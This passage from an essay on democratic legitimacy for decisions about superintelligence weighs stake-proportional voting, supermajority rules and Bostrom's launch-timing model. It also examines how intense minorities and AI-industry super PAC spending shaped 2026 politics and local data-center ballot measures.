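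A bigger difficulty is that the clerk may not use her five votes. If all 60 supporters in society A turn out, the opponents need 12 of their 40 members to vote to force a tie (12 × 5 = 60). Proportional votes can therefore make up for a lot of apathy, but they can't help a group in which hardly anyone has noticed the threat. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would not let someone else cast the clerk's votes. They accept trustees for children and for people with the most serious cognitive disabilities, but think officially ranking ordinary adults by competence would humiliate those near the bottom.

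### Death for everyone, or lost pay

If the danger is that superintelligence will kill everyone, people's stakes are nearly equal, so making power follow stakes would give each person one vote. A woman of thirty would lose more years than a man of ninety, but few people would give him less say in whether to risk his life. Children and future generations have even more to lose, but Brighouse and Fleurbaey would have the whole electorate represent them instead of giving parents extra votes.

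But those equal votes would belong to everyone in the world, not only to Americans. A US referendum would exclude the roughly 96 percent of humanity who live elsewhere, although they would die too. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept this implication and think decisions with worldwide effects call for some kind of world government.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey normally oppose giving experts extra votes and think experts should persuade people instead. They allow a possible exception when everyone has the same interests and only information differs, which is roughly the case when everyone faces the same danger. The Statement's separate requirement of a scientific consensus fits that exception well.

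If superintelligence instead reduces people's income or status, their stakes would differ, and so would their voting power. A plumber whose trade survives has less at stake than the payroll clerk. A surgeon who loses prestige but keeps her house and savings probably also has less at stake than the clerk, especially if *f* gives priority to the badly off.

Angell and Huseby argue that the amount of money at stake doesn't determine how strong an interest is. A few poor people who would lose a place essential to their way of life may together have more at stake than a billionaire protecting an investment. So the owner of an AI company can't claim an enormous stake merely because a ban would cost him billions of dollars.

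### What low salience shows

Very few Americans named AI as the top issue in 2026 polls, but people can ignore an issue for several reasons even when they have a lot at stake.

The payroll clerk's stakes are just as large when she has no strong feelings about AI. She may not know that AI could do her job, or she may know but have more urgent worries this year. She may also have decided that nobody can stop it and trained herself not to mind. Brighouse and Fleurbaey consider this last kind of case particularly difficult, and give the example of women who support decisions that keep them subordinate.

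She may also understand exactly what would happen and not care, because she dislikes the job and plans to retire soon. Then her indifference is evidence that she has less at stake, since people's interests depend partly on their own view of what makes their lives go well. An assessor who gave her five votes would have overestimated her stake.

A pollster could begin to separate these explanations by telling her what superintelligence might do to her job, giving her time to think, and asking again. If she is still indifferent, that is some evidence that she has less to lose than it seemed. Until then, her silence is mostly evidence that she is thinking about other things.

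Information also matters because, as Angell and Huseby object, a badly off voter may use extra votes to support policies that make him worse off. Brighouse and Fleurbaey hope that well-designed public discussion would correct mistakes about what policies do. Informing the clerk is therefore at least as important as giving her more votes.

### Who would assess the stakes?

Goodin points out in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024) that asking people how much they have at stake would invite them to exaggerate. He would rather avoid assessing stakes. He argues that a legislature handles so many matters that people with large stakes in some usually have small stakes in others, so one vote each is roughly fair. He doubts that this works for a body with a single purpose, such as a school board. A referendum or commission on superintelligence would also have a single purpose, so this defense of equal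 votes would not apply.

An independent assessor would still need a view about which interests count and how much priority to give the badly off. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say this view should come from a theory of justice. Angell and Huseby object that people disagree about justice and ought to settle the matter democratically, rather than have one answer already built into how votes are allocated. This is a serious problem, because before the public could vote on the right *f*, somebody would have to decide how many votes each person had.

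Angell and Huseby's other main objection seems to rest on a misreading. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's formula measures a stake by the difference a decision makes to a person, so someone it barely affects gets few votes. Angell and Huseby take it to measure how far a person is from what justice entitles her to, which would give two equally well-off people equal stakes even if a decision transformed one's life and barely affected the other's. They themselves support votes in proportion to how much each decision affects people. They also think autonomy matters more for people who have little of it, so whoever assessed stakes under their proposal would need to make a similar moral judgment.

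Brighouse and Fleurbaey describe the principle as a rough guide, without requiring exact proportions. A little evidence suggests that people would accept a rough version. Dimdins, Montgomery and Norell (2011), in *Egalitarian vs. proportional voting in various contexts*, asked 102 students in Latvia to rank five ways of voting on a local building project. The two most popular gave more votes to people who lived closer. One gave three votes to each resident of the adjacent blocks, two to others in the district and one to everyone else in the city. The other gave these groups two, one and none. The least popular let only the adjacent residents vote.

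Some students read that people in these three groups would lose €20,000, €2,000 and nothing. Votes strictly proportional to those losses would be ten, one and none. Yet these students rated the three-two-one scheme more highly than students who saw no figures did. They apparently wanted to favor people with more at stake without excluding anyone, which is much milder than proportionality.

### When experts disagree about the risk

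If votes are proportional to stakes, each person's share of the votes depends only on how their stake compares with other people's. Experts disagree about how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone, but if its only effect is a chance of death that everyone shares, the disagreement doesn't change anyone's share of the votes, because doubling the chance doubles every stake.

The disagreement matters if superintelligence would also affect jobs. In society A, suppose the 40 are workers, the 60 are customers, and each person would lose a further 100 units in a disaster. If the chance of disaster is 10 percent, each worker has an expected loss of 15 units and each customer has an expected loss of 9 (a gain of 1, minus an expected 10 from disaster).

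| Chance of disaster | Worker expects | Customer expects | Worker's votes for each customer vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −5 | +1 | 5 |
| 1% | −6 | 0 | Customer has no votes |
| 10% | −15 | −9 | 1.7 |
| 50% | −55 | −49 | 1.1 |

A commission that couldn't decide which experts to believe couldn't set exact numbers of votes. But it would know that once the chance of disaster is more than a few percent, the votes become more equal as the danger grows.

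At a 1 percent risk of disaster, the customer's small gain exactly cancels the danger, so the formula absurdly gives him no votes on a decision that could kill him. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's formula treats the results of each option as known, and a simple average is a poor way to extend it to risks. It would be better to average the size of the effect with and without a disaster, so that gains and losses can't cancel out. The customer's stake would then be about 2 and the worker's 6.

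Brighouse and Fleurbaey see nothing wrong with people voting on conflicting beliefs, as long as the beliefs are reasonably well informed. Their view lets the worker and the customer each vote according to the experts they trust, but it doesn't settle how many votes the commission should give them.

### Whether fewer votes are an insult

The philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Niko Kolodny object that people with unequal votes can't relate to one another as equals. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* replies that they can, and that unequal votes are sometimes more just. The reason for the inequality matters. John Stuart Mill wanted extra votes for educated people because he thought they had better judgment, which implies that everyone else's is worse. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject Mill's scheme. Under theirs, a plumber has fewer votes than a payroll clerk because he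 has less to lose, which doesn't imply that his judgment is worse.

He might still feel that he had too little say. In *Having enough of a say*, Bengtson and Nielsen (2025) point out that the value of a vote depends on how many votes other people have. One vote makes you a dictator if nobody else has any, but is worth little if everyone else has two. Suppose the 60 supporters in society A are plumbers, the 40 opponents are clerks, and each group votes as a bloc. If each plumber gets one vote and each clerk gets five, the plumbers are 60 percent of the public but have only 23 percent of the votes, so they always lose. With equal votes, the clerks always lose. Making votes proportional to stakes ensures that the losing group is the one with less at stake in total.

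## Does an intense minority have a stronger claim to block than to build?

Quadratic voting and votes in proportion to stakes both treat the two sides alike. Either rule blocks superintelligence in society A, where 40 people would lose 5 units each, and allows it in society B, where 40 people would gain 5 units each. Many opponents would reject this because they think someone who refuses a danger has a stronger claim than someone who wants a benefit, even if both have the same amount at stake and care equally.

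### Imposing a risk and withholding a benefit

The argument for this asymmetry has four premises:

1. Building superintelligence imposes a risk on people who refuse it.
2. Not building it leaves everyone as they were.
3. Imposing a risk on people needs more justification than withholding a benefit from them.
4. Some of the possible harm is irreversible, whereas a society that has not built superintelligence can still build it later.

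In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) illustrates imposed risk with a taxi ride. The driver reaches a drawbridge as it starts to lift and offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström adds that the driver at least asks, while AI companies have asked hardly any of the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

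The argument goes too far if it gives each person a veto. Häggström accepts that letting everyone refuse would in effect prohibit any project that affects many people. It is also unreasonable to refuse every risk, however small. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in return for continued AI development, and puts his own at 2 percent. Applying even that limit to each new model separately could be dangerous. If every release carried a separate 2 percent risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

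A more moderate version gives nobody a veto but weighs imposed losses more heavily than withheld gains. Its defenders need to explain why losses should count for more, and roughly how much more.

### Why large losses call for large majorities

One possible reason comes from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who asked which voting rule a self-interested person would choose before knowing what the votes would be about. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), they say this person should consider two costs.

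*External costs* are the losses that a person expects from other people's decisions. If any resident could order street repairs at public expense, for example, each would order too many for their own street and everyone would pay. External costs fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero under unanimity, because each person can then veto whatever would harm them. *Decision costs* are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise as more people have to agree, steeply so near unanimity, when each holdout can demand large concessions. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs.

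Buchanan and Tullock draw these costs as curves without numbers, but simple formulas with similar shapes show how the best rule changes with the size of the possible loss, *H*. Suppose external costs are *H* × (1 − *s*) and decision costs are 1 / (1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of people who must agree. Their sum is smallest when 1 − *s* equals 1 / √*H*. The best share is therefore 50 percent when *H* is 4, 80 percent when *H* is 25, and 99 percent when *H* is 10,000.

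Buchanan and Tullock similarly conclude that people would want near-unanimity for decisions that could take away their established rights. In their example, a landowner who wants an exception to a zoning law may need nearly all the neighbors to agree. They see nothing special about a simple majority and consider 51 percent support hardly better than 49 percent.

This seems to help opponents of superintelligence, since the loss they fear is everyone's death, but a near-unanimity rule protects whoever has the right at the start. A ban would stop AI companies from doing something now legal, so they could demand near-unanimity before anyone imposed it. Opponents would have to show that people already have a right not to face the risk. If the Statement's prohibition became law, builders would be in the landowner's position and need permission.

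The model also gives no reason to treat a withheld benefit as less important than an imposed loss. In another chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock count failing to act together for mutual benefit as a cost like any other.

### When a simple majority is best

The Rae-Taylor theorem, by contrast, favors simple majority rule. Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, worked out its first version for a committee whose members are each equally likely to support or oppose any proposal. The committee can disappoint a member by blocking a change they want or by imposing one they don't. Rae looked for the rule that makes disappointment least likely.

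A committee of five has 32 equally likely combinations of yes and no. The table counts those that disappoint a given member.

| Votes needed to pass | Wanted change blocked | Unwanted change imposed | Total | Total if imposed changes count five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 75 |
| 2 | 1 | 11 | 12 | 56 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| 4 | 11 | 1 | 12 | 16 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

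A simple majority of three gives the lowest ordinary total. This assumes the two kinds of disappointment are equally bad, and Rae notes that a conservative might give more weight to unwanted change. If unwanted changes are five times as bad, as in the last column, unanimity is best. The L / (L + G) threshold also leads to unanimity, because it requires more than 83 percent support and four votes out of five are only 80 percent.

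But the weights can also favor change. If a blocked change is five times as bad as an imposed one, total harm is lowest when any single member can authorize a change.

So neither model supports a special claim to block. People who did not know which of the 100 members of society they would be could expect to lose 1.4 units from building superintelligence in society A and gain 1.4 in society B, so they would want it only in B. But in practice, people with terminal illnesses and shareholders in AI companies already have a good idea which side they are on. Buchanan and Tullock warn that their analysis has little relevance to a society with sharp, predictable divisions in which one group already has the advantage.

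The case for the asymmetry therefore has to be moral, and it depends heavily on the premise that not building leaves people as they were. In *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, Rae (1975) argues that universal consent is impossible because leaving things alone is also a choice that someone may oppose. He quotes Dahl and the economist Charles Lindblom, who wrote that "government inaction is as much a choice of policy as government action." If every change needed everyone's consent, Rae points out, he could refuse to give up his twenty-seventh fur coat while someone else's sick child went hungry.

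### Delay also costs lives

Supporters of superintelligence can say something similar about people who are dying now. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse aging. A woman with six months to live would die before a five-year ban ended, so for her it would be as irreversible as a permanent one.

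Bostrom considers only people who are already alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it immediately has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33 percent.

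Waiting can still be worthwhile if researchers use the time to make superintelligence safer. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence, *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Rearranging Bostrom's formula shows that the best time to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

With Bostrom's life expectancies, *m*₀ is 0.025 and *m*₁ is about 0.0007. If safety work reduces the risk by 10 percent a year, *r* is about 0.105 and the best time to launch is when the risk reaches about 19 percent. At that point, another year of safety work would save about as many people as would die of ordinary causes during that year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best delay of eight months if the risk starts at 20 percent and a little over nine years if it starts at 50 percent.

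These are averages, and the formula's results vary widely with how long a person has left to live. Someone with two years left should be willing to launch at a risk of 82 percent, while someone with 60 years left should wait until the risk falls to 13 percent. Bostrom agrees that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch, and argues that giving priority to the worst off would shorten the best delay further.

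The results also depend on how much people value the distant future. If the risk is 50 percent and safety never improves, launching immediately is best in the basic model, but never launching is best if people discount future years of life by 3 percent a year.

Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He tentatively advises moving quickly until artificial general intelligence is possible, then perhaps pausing briefly before deploying it, because researchers can learn most about safety from the actual system. The Statement's prohibition would stop development before that stage. Bostrom also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent, which weakens the premise that a society can always build later.

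### Surgery without the patient's consent

A dying man may choose risky surgery for himself, but not for his neighbor. Häggström complains in *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, that Bostrom's paper contains "not a word about consent." Jan Kulveit also objected, in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that the surgery analogy leaves the decision to a planner and ignores the patient's own preferences. People may want more than long and pleasant lives. Some want the world to continue after them, or to live in a world they understand.

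The life-expectancy calculation also ignores how the deaths are distributed. Bostrom notes that the probability of disaster could instead stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. If a launch were certain to kill 97 people in 100 and give the other three 1,400 years each, those three would live 4,200 years in total, compared with 4,000 for all 100 without superintelligence. Hardly anyone would think the extra 200 years justified killing the 97. That judgment supports the premise that imposing harm needs more justification than withholding a benefit.

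Leaving out future generations also makes a large difference. Häggström and many other people care about them. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, considered the survival of humanity as a whole and found that it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent. That is far below Bostrom's 97 percent, but still more than many opponents would accept. In the online discussion, Bostrom replied to critics that he does not think only the interests of existing people matter, but that those interests are worth analyzing separately.

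He also agreed that progress in ordinary longevity medicine would make a longer wait reasonable. If such medicine might cure the 40 people in society B, each of them has less than 5 units to gain from superintelligence.

Häggström insists on consent from "a solid majority of the world's population," but he does not ask for a minority veto. Under a majority rule like this, society A might well build superintelligence with 60 percent support, however much the other 40 percent stood to lose.

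Suppose one of the four people in Häggström's taxi is having a heart attack and will die unless the driver jumps the gap to reach a hospital. If the jump has a 1 percent chance of killing all four, the expected number of deaths is 0.04, compared with one if the driver waits. Most people would probably want the driver to jump, even if another passenger objected. If the risk is 20 percent, jumping still has fewer expected deaths, at 0.8, but the objecting passenger has a much stronger complaint. The moral difference between imposing harm and failing to prevent it can reasonably decide a close case like this, but not one in which waiting is 25 times as deadly.

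### If another country builds it anyway

Waiting would not keep people safe if a rival country built superintelligence instead. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire, because work might move to less cooperative states or continue in secret. The opponents in society A might then face the danger even after winning the vote at home.

The risk that a rival will build superintelligence anyway doesn't automatically defeat the minority's claim to block it. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that a rival will build it if society A refuses, and no chance if society A builds it first. If the effects are the same whoever builds it, society A's decision matters only in the remaining 20 percent of cases. The sum of gains and losses from building shrinks from −140 to −28, but it still favors refusing.

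The opponents should change their minds if the rival's system would be sufficiently worse. If it would harm each of them by 7 units instead of 5, refusing would give each an expected loss of 5.6 units (80 percent of 7), so they would do better to let their own country build.

However, building at home might not stop the rival. Both countries might build and neglect safety in order to finish first. The rival's leaders can use the same argument to justify their own project, and each project then gives the other country a reason to continue. A treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose could make refusing to build safer for both countries, if each could detect cheating by the other.

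### How much to discount supporters' gains

The remaining question is how much less a withheld gain should count than an imposed loss. The table shows the sums for both societies when supporters' gains are discounted.

| Discount on supporters' gains | Society A | Society B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 − 200 = −140 | 200 − 60 = +140 |
| 50% | 30 − 200 = −170 | 100 − 60 = +40 |
| 70% | 18 − 200 = −182 | 60 − 60 = 0 |
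| 80% | 12 − 200 = −188 | 40 − 60 = −20 |

Society A should not build superintelligence whatever the discount, because the opponents have more at stake even without one. In society B, the verdict changes only if the discount exceeds 70 percent, which means counting an imposed loss more than 3.3 times as much as a withheld gain of the same size.

A discount that large is hard to defend in society B if the 40 have illnesses that superintelligence would cure. It would be easier to defend if the 60 faced a small chance of death and the 40 wanted only cheaper services. The numbers could be the same in both cases, so the discount should depend on the kind of harm and benefit, not only on who wants to block.

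Opponents also have a stronger claim to a delay than to a permanent ban. Suppose waiting five years would halve the losses of the 60 opponents in society B, but four of the 40 supporters would die in the meantime. The other 36 would gain 180 units and the opponents would lose 30, for a net gain of 150, compared with 140 from building immediately. If eight supporters died during the delay, the net gain would be only 130, and building immediately would be better.

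## Why small, intense groups often win, and whether that shows consent

Americans who care more about an issue or have more at stake in it get no extra votes, but small, intense groups often get their way. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, large majorities of Americans supported new gun regulations, and Congress passed none. *Politicians Side with Intense Minorities* (Hill 2022) argues that opponents probably prevailed by showing politicians how strongly they felt. If the same can happen with AI, a vote in Congress to end a prohibition on superintelligence wouldn't by itself prove public buy-in.

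### How candidates learn who cares

Hill (2022) argues in *Frustrated Majorities* that even candidates who want only votes will sometimes side with a minority, because people who care intensely about an issue are more likely to vote on it. On this account, a minority can win without the causes people often blame, such as lobbyists or politicians who ignore the public.

Hill (2022), in *A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action*, works this out for two candidates and three voters. Two voters want one policy and the third wants the opposite. The candidates know who wants what, but not how much anyone cares. Getting their way is worth 1 unit to a voter who cares mildly and, in Hill's example, 6 units to one who cares intensely. The election then has five steps:

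1. Each voter learns how much they care.
2. Each voter decides whether to do something costly, such as donating, volunteering or writing letters.
3. The candidates see who acted, and each commits to a policy.
4. Everyone votes, partly for reasons unrelated to the policy, such as a candidate's personality.
5. The winner carries out the promised policy.

Suppose these unrelated reasons can be worth anything up to 10 units in either candidate's favor. If one candidate sides with an intense minority voter and the other sides with two mild majority voters, the minority voter has an 80 percent chance of voting for the first candidate, and each majority voter still has a 45 percent chance of doing so. The first candidate can therefore expect 1.7 of the three votes. The rival does best by also siding with the minority voter, so the majority doesn't get the policy it prefers, whichever candidate is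 elected.

Candidates in Hill's model side with the minority when its members' intensities add up to more than the majority's. In society A, the 40 opponents' total of 200 units exceeds the 60 supporters' total of 60, so both candidates would oppose building superintelligence. In society B, both would promise to build it. By seeking votes, the candidates therefore reach the same result that adding up gains and losses would give, with no change to the voting rules.

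As with quadratic voting, a claim to care intensely is believable only if it requires a sacrifice. Suppose one voter in four cares intensely, and acting means giving up about 0.56 units. A minority voter who acts will get their way only if both majority voters are mild, which has a 56 percent chance (0.75 × 0.75). That chance is worth 0.56 units to a mild minority voter, no more than they would give up by acting, and about 3.4 units to an intense one. So only the intense voter has a good reason to act.

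All this effort can leave society better off than if the majority always won. In the same example, the minority wins 14 percent of the time, gaining 6 units while the majority loses 2. The average net gain is 0.56 units per election, which exceeds the 0.42 units of effort the three voters put into action. If intense voters cared only five times as much as mild ones, the gain and the effort would be exactly equal.

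Silence is harder to interpret. Hill finds that when intense feeling is fairly rare, there can also be a stable outcome in which majority voters never act, even if they care intensely, because they expect to win anyway. The majority of Americans who oppose building superintelligence without proof of safety might be quiet for the same reason, so a politician who took their silence for indifference or consent could be wrong.

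### What the model leaves out

Besides guns, Hill examines one other case in detail, stem cell research in the early 2000s. Majorities wanted federal funding for embryonic stem cell research, but federal policy stayed strict for most of the decade. Both cases fit the theory, but an intense minority won in both, so they can't show how often intense minorities lose. In *Frustrated Majorities*, a review of Hill's book, Goidel, Davis and Gåddie (2023) ask whether the theory can predict which majorities will lose, rather than explain their defeats afterward.

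They also doubt that politicians know what voters want. Politicians often misjudge public opinion, perhaps because they infer it from the same letters and donations that are supposed to reveal intensity. A senator who hears from 500 opponents of data centers and 20 supporters may learn who writes letters but little about what the state's voters think. Hill, in *Response to Kirby Goidel, Nicholas T. Davis, and Keith Gaddie's Review*, agrees that this possibility needs more study. He adds that even politicians who knew exactly what voters wanted, and how strongly, would sometimes side with a minority, but only if it was large and intense enough.

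Money is a bigger difficulty in the case of AI. Hill answers the worry about rich donors by arguing that a $1,000 gift costs a billionaire almost nothing, who therefore has to give far more to show the same strength of feeling. That works only if politicians discount rich donors' gifts accordingly. Hill's model also treats donations purely as a signal, which candidates cannot spend. Real donations pay for advertising, so a donor can affect an election without showing that anyone cares intensely. And a bookkeeper working two jobs may lack the money and time to show how much she cares.

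### Small groups organize more easily

Hill's three voters each have a good chance of changing the outcome. Among millions of voters, one more letter hardly matters, so even people who care intensely have a reason to leave the writing to others. Hill's conclusion would still hold if candidates considered a group intense only when every member acts, but it is hard to imagine a real politician applying that test.

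The economist Mancur Olson made this problem central to the study of interest groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a group wins a favorable law, every member benefits, including those who did nothing. In a large group, each person therefore does best by letting others pay for the campaign. A small group can avoid this problem if one member gains enough to pay for the whole campaign. Large groups usually need to offer another incentive, such as legal help that a union gives only to workers who join.

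Suppose a law would be worth $100 million to each of five AI companies and would cost 100 million households $10 each. Lobbying for it would cost $20 million. Any one of the companies could pay for all the lobbying and still come out $80 million ahead. The households would lose $1 billion altogether, twice what the companies would gain, but no single household could stop the law by spending the $10 it stands to lose. In Hill's model, candidates would side with the households, but on Olson's account the companies would probably win because they are easier to organize.

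The same reasoning applies to AI's opponents. People who live beside a proposed data center are few, have a lot at stake and can easily meet in person. Those who fear superintelligence are spread across the world, and each would benefit from a ban whether or not they campaigned for it. So we should expect effective local campaigns against data centers long before an equally effective campaign against superintelligence, even if more people fear superintelligence.

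### What the AI industry bought

Politicians saw little sign in spring 2026 that voters would punish them over AI. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, a survey of senior congressional staff, asked which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Six percent named AI or data centers (7 percent of Democrats and 5 percent of Republicans), while 93 percent named inflation and the cost of living. Polls in which few people chose AI as the top issue suggest that the staff were roughly right.

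Organized groups have a good opportunity to influence issues that few people vote on. Leading the Future, a network launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. It works mainly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. NOTUS (2026) reports that the network and affiliated nonprofits raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and had $70 million left at the start of 2026. A tracker run by the newsletter Citation Needed shows that the super PACs themselves had raised $80.8 million and spent $37.3 million as of autumn 2026. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also a major donor.

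A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive gave the network $1 million, and that the company has given millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it is spent on elections. So both sides of the industry's dispute had wealthy backers. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

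By July, 25 of the 28 candidates that Leading the Future had supported in primaries had won, one had lost and two had yet to face voters, according to CNBC. The rival network's nonprofit, Public First Action, had also won all but one of the races it entered. Both did so well because they often supported likely winners. For example, Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reports that Leading the Future spent $500,000 on Jessica Steinmann in a Texas primary, where she already had Donald Trump's endorsement.

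Cryptocurrency companies had used this strategy earlier. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that their main super PAC network won all 74 of the 2026 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted crypto and AI together and found that, by the morning after the November election, their side had lost nine of the 12 competitive races with a declared winner.

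The two AI networks' most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Fortune (2026) puts the combined total at $27 million, counting other pro-safety groups. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won 39 percent of the vote. Leading the Future achieved its aim, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and he promised in his victory speech not to take cues from either company, so his win is hardly evidence that the district's voters wanted less regulation.

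In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and suggests that the networks had noticed how unpopular AI was. That may be right, but a strategy of supporting likely winners would produce the same pattern.

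Opponents of the industry can read too much into these results too. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost as AI "boosters." But Republicans did badly overall, and they were much friendlier to data centers than Democrats. A list of defeated Republicans would therefore include many boosters even if no voter had considered AI. Andrews' advertisements combined the data center with Trump and the cost of living, so we can't isolate the data center's effect there either.

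Voters often didn't know that a race had anything to do with AI. NBC News found that early advertisements from AI-funded groups discussed immigration enforcement, Trump and health care. If these advertisements changed votes, they did so through issues such as immigration, and the industry gained an ally in Congress without asking voters about AI.

### Protesters and campaigners

Opponents without a billionaire's money can show how strongly they feel by giving their time. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* reports that the environmental group Food & Water Watch called for a national moratorium on new data centers in October 2025. Its policy director said that most people dismissed the idea at first. Within months, other groups had joined, Senator Sanders was preparing a bill, and dozens of cities and counties were considering pauses.

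Protests against advanced AI itself have been much smaller. PauseAI, a group founded in 2023 to demand a halt to the most powerful systems, drew dozens of people to a protest outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025. That September, a handful of people went on hunger strike outside the offices of DeepMind and Anthropic. By Hill's reasoning, a hunger striker shows far more intensity than someone who signs the Statement on Superintelligence, which takes about a minute. But one hunger striker doesn't show how many other people feel the same way, and Hill's candidates need to know both how strongly people feel and how many of them there are.

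Organizers can also make support look more spontaneous than it is. Citation Needed describes Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future, which runs "grassroots" campaigns against stricter regulation and presents them as broad public backing. Build American AI does not have to disclose its donors. If a company pays for the buses, signs and prewritten letters, people can join in with very little effort, and a politician can no longer infer from their participation that they care intensely.

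Politicians seem to have responded to the opposition anyway. Andrew Mamo, the campaign adviser whom Mills quotes, noticed that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won, so this shift was clearly not enough to decide either race.

### Forty-one votes on data centers

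On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centers and took the restrictive side in 40. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists all the measures.

| Measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Approved |
| Partial ban | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved |
| Zoning regulations | 2 | Approved |
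| Voter approval for certain developments | 2 | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Rejected |
| Rezoning land to allow data centers | 4 | Rejected |
| Adding data centers to a site's permitted uses | 1 | Rejected |
| Upholding terms for talks with a developer | 1 | Rejected |
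| Review requirement for certain developments | 1 | Rejected |

The restrictive side lost only the last measure, in Harwood, North Dakota. Voters had also chosen limits in all six local contests earlier in the year. Three more contests were due in December, two in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one in Mandan, North Dakota.

The record is impressive, but it is not a national sample. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures, including four rezoning questions in Wilmington. Nine of the 41 had no legal force. Measures generally reach the ballot because somebody has proposed a data center or organized against one, so towns where nobody minded are probably missing.

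Opponents can win so consistently, even though few Americans chose AI or data centers as their top issue, because people don't have to rank issues to vote on a ballot measure. A woman who cares most about her rent would not choose a senator based on data centers, but she can vote against a data center in her town without giving up anything on rent. Since about seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data center in their own community, the restrictive side should win in most towns even if hardly anyone there feels strongly.

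An example from Drutman's *The Paradoxical Reason Republicans Win Elections Despite Unpopular Policies*, adapted here to AI, shows how much bundling issues together can matter. Two parties disagree about data centers, guns and farm subsidies, and on each issue 80 voters in 100 agree with the Red Party. But 20 people care only about getting data centers built, another 20 care only about guns, and another 20 only about subsidies. Each group agrees with the Black Party on the one issue it cares about. All 60 vote for the Black Party, which wins even though 80 percent of voters oppose its position on every issue. If voters decide on data centers in a separate ballot measure instead, the data centers lose by 80 to 20.

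There is some evidence that this happens in practice. Matsusaka (2010), in *Popular Control of Public Policy*, found that US state policies were more likely to match majority opinion where citizens could vote on laws directly. So the measures are better evidence of which side local people were on than any race for Congress, though like any yes-or-no vote, they are poor evidence of how strongly people felt.

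Votes on data centers also reflect views about the buildings themselves. Someone who votes against a data center because of electricity bills may still hope that a company builds superintelligence in another state next year. Someone terrified of superintelligence might vote for a data center because the town needs the tax revenue and the company would otherwise build 30 miles away. Mamo warned against treating the opposition as a national mandate, since some places want the development. A town that bans data centers would still be affected by superintelligence trained elsewhere.

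### What a victory can prove

Suppose Congress passed a law allowing companies to build superintelligence. Most of the public might have wanted it, a small group might have wanted it so badly that politicians feared losing its votes, or a few companies might have paid for enough advertisements about an unrelated issue, such as immigration. The law would be the same in each case, but only the first case would be public buy-in in the sense of wide support.

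How much a law's passage tells us about public support depends on how likely it was to pass without that support. If Congress would pass a law 80 percent of the time when most people wanted it and 60 percent of the time when they didn't, its passage should raise a 50 percent estimate of majority support to only 57 percent. If money and organization counted for less, and Congress passed the law only 10 percent of the time without majority support, the estimate should rise to 89 percent. Nobody knows the true percentages for AI. But the industry's losses in competitive races suggest that its money could not easily defeat a hostile majority that was paying attention, and its quiet spending on safe seats would matter most when the public wasn't paying attention.

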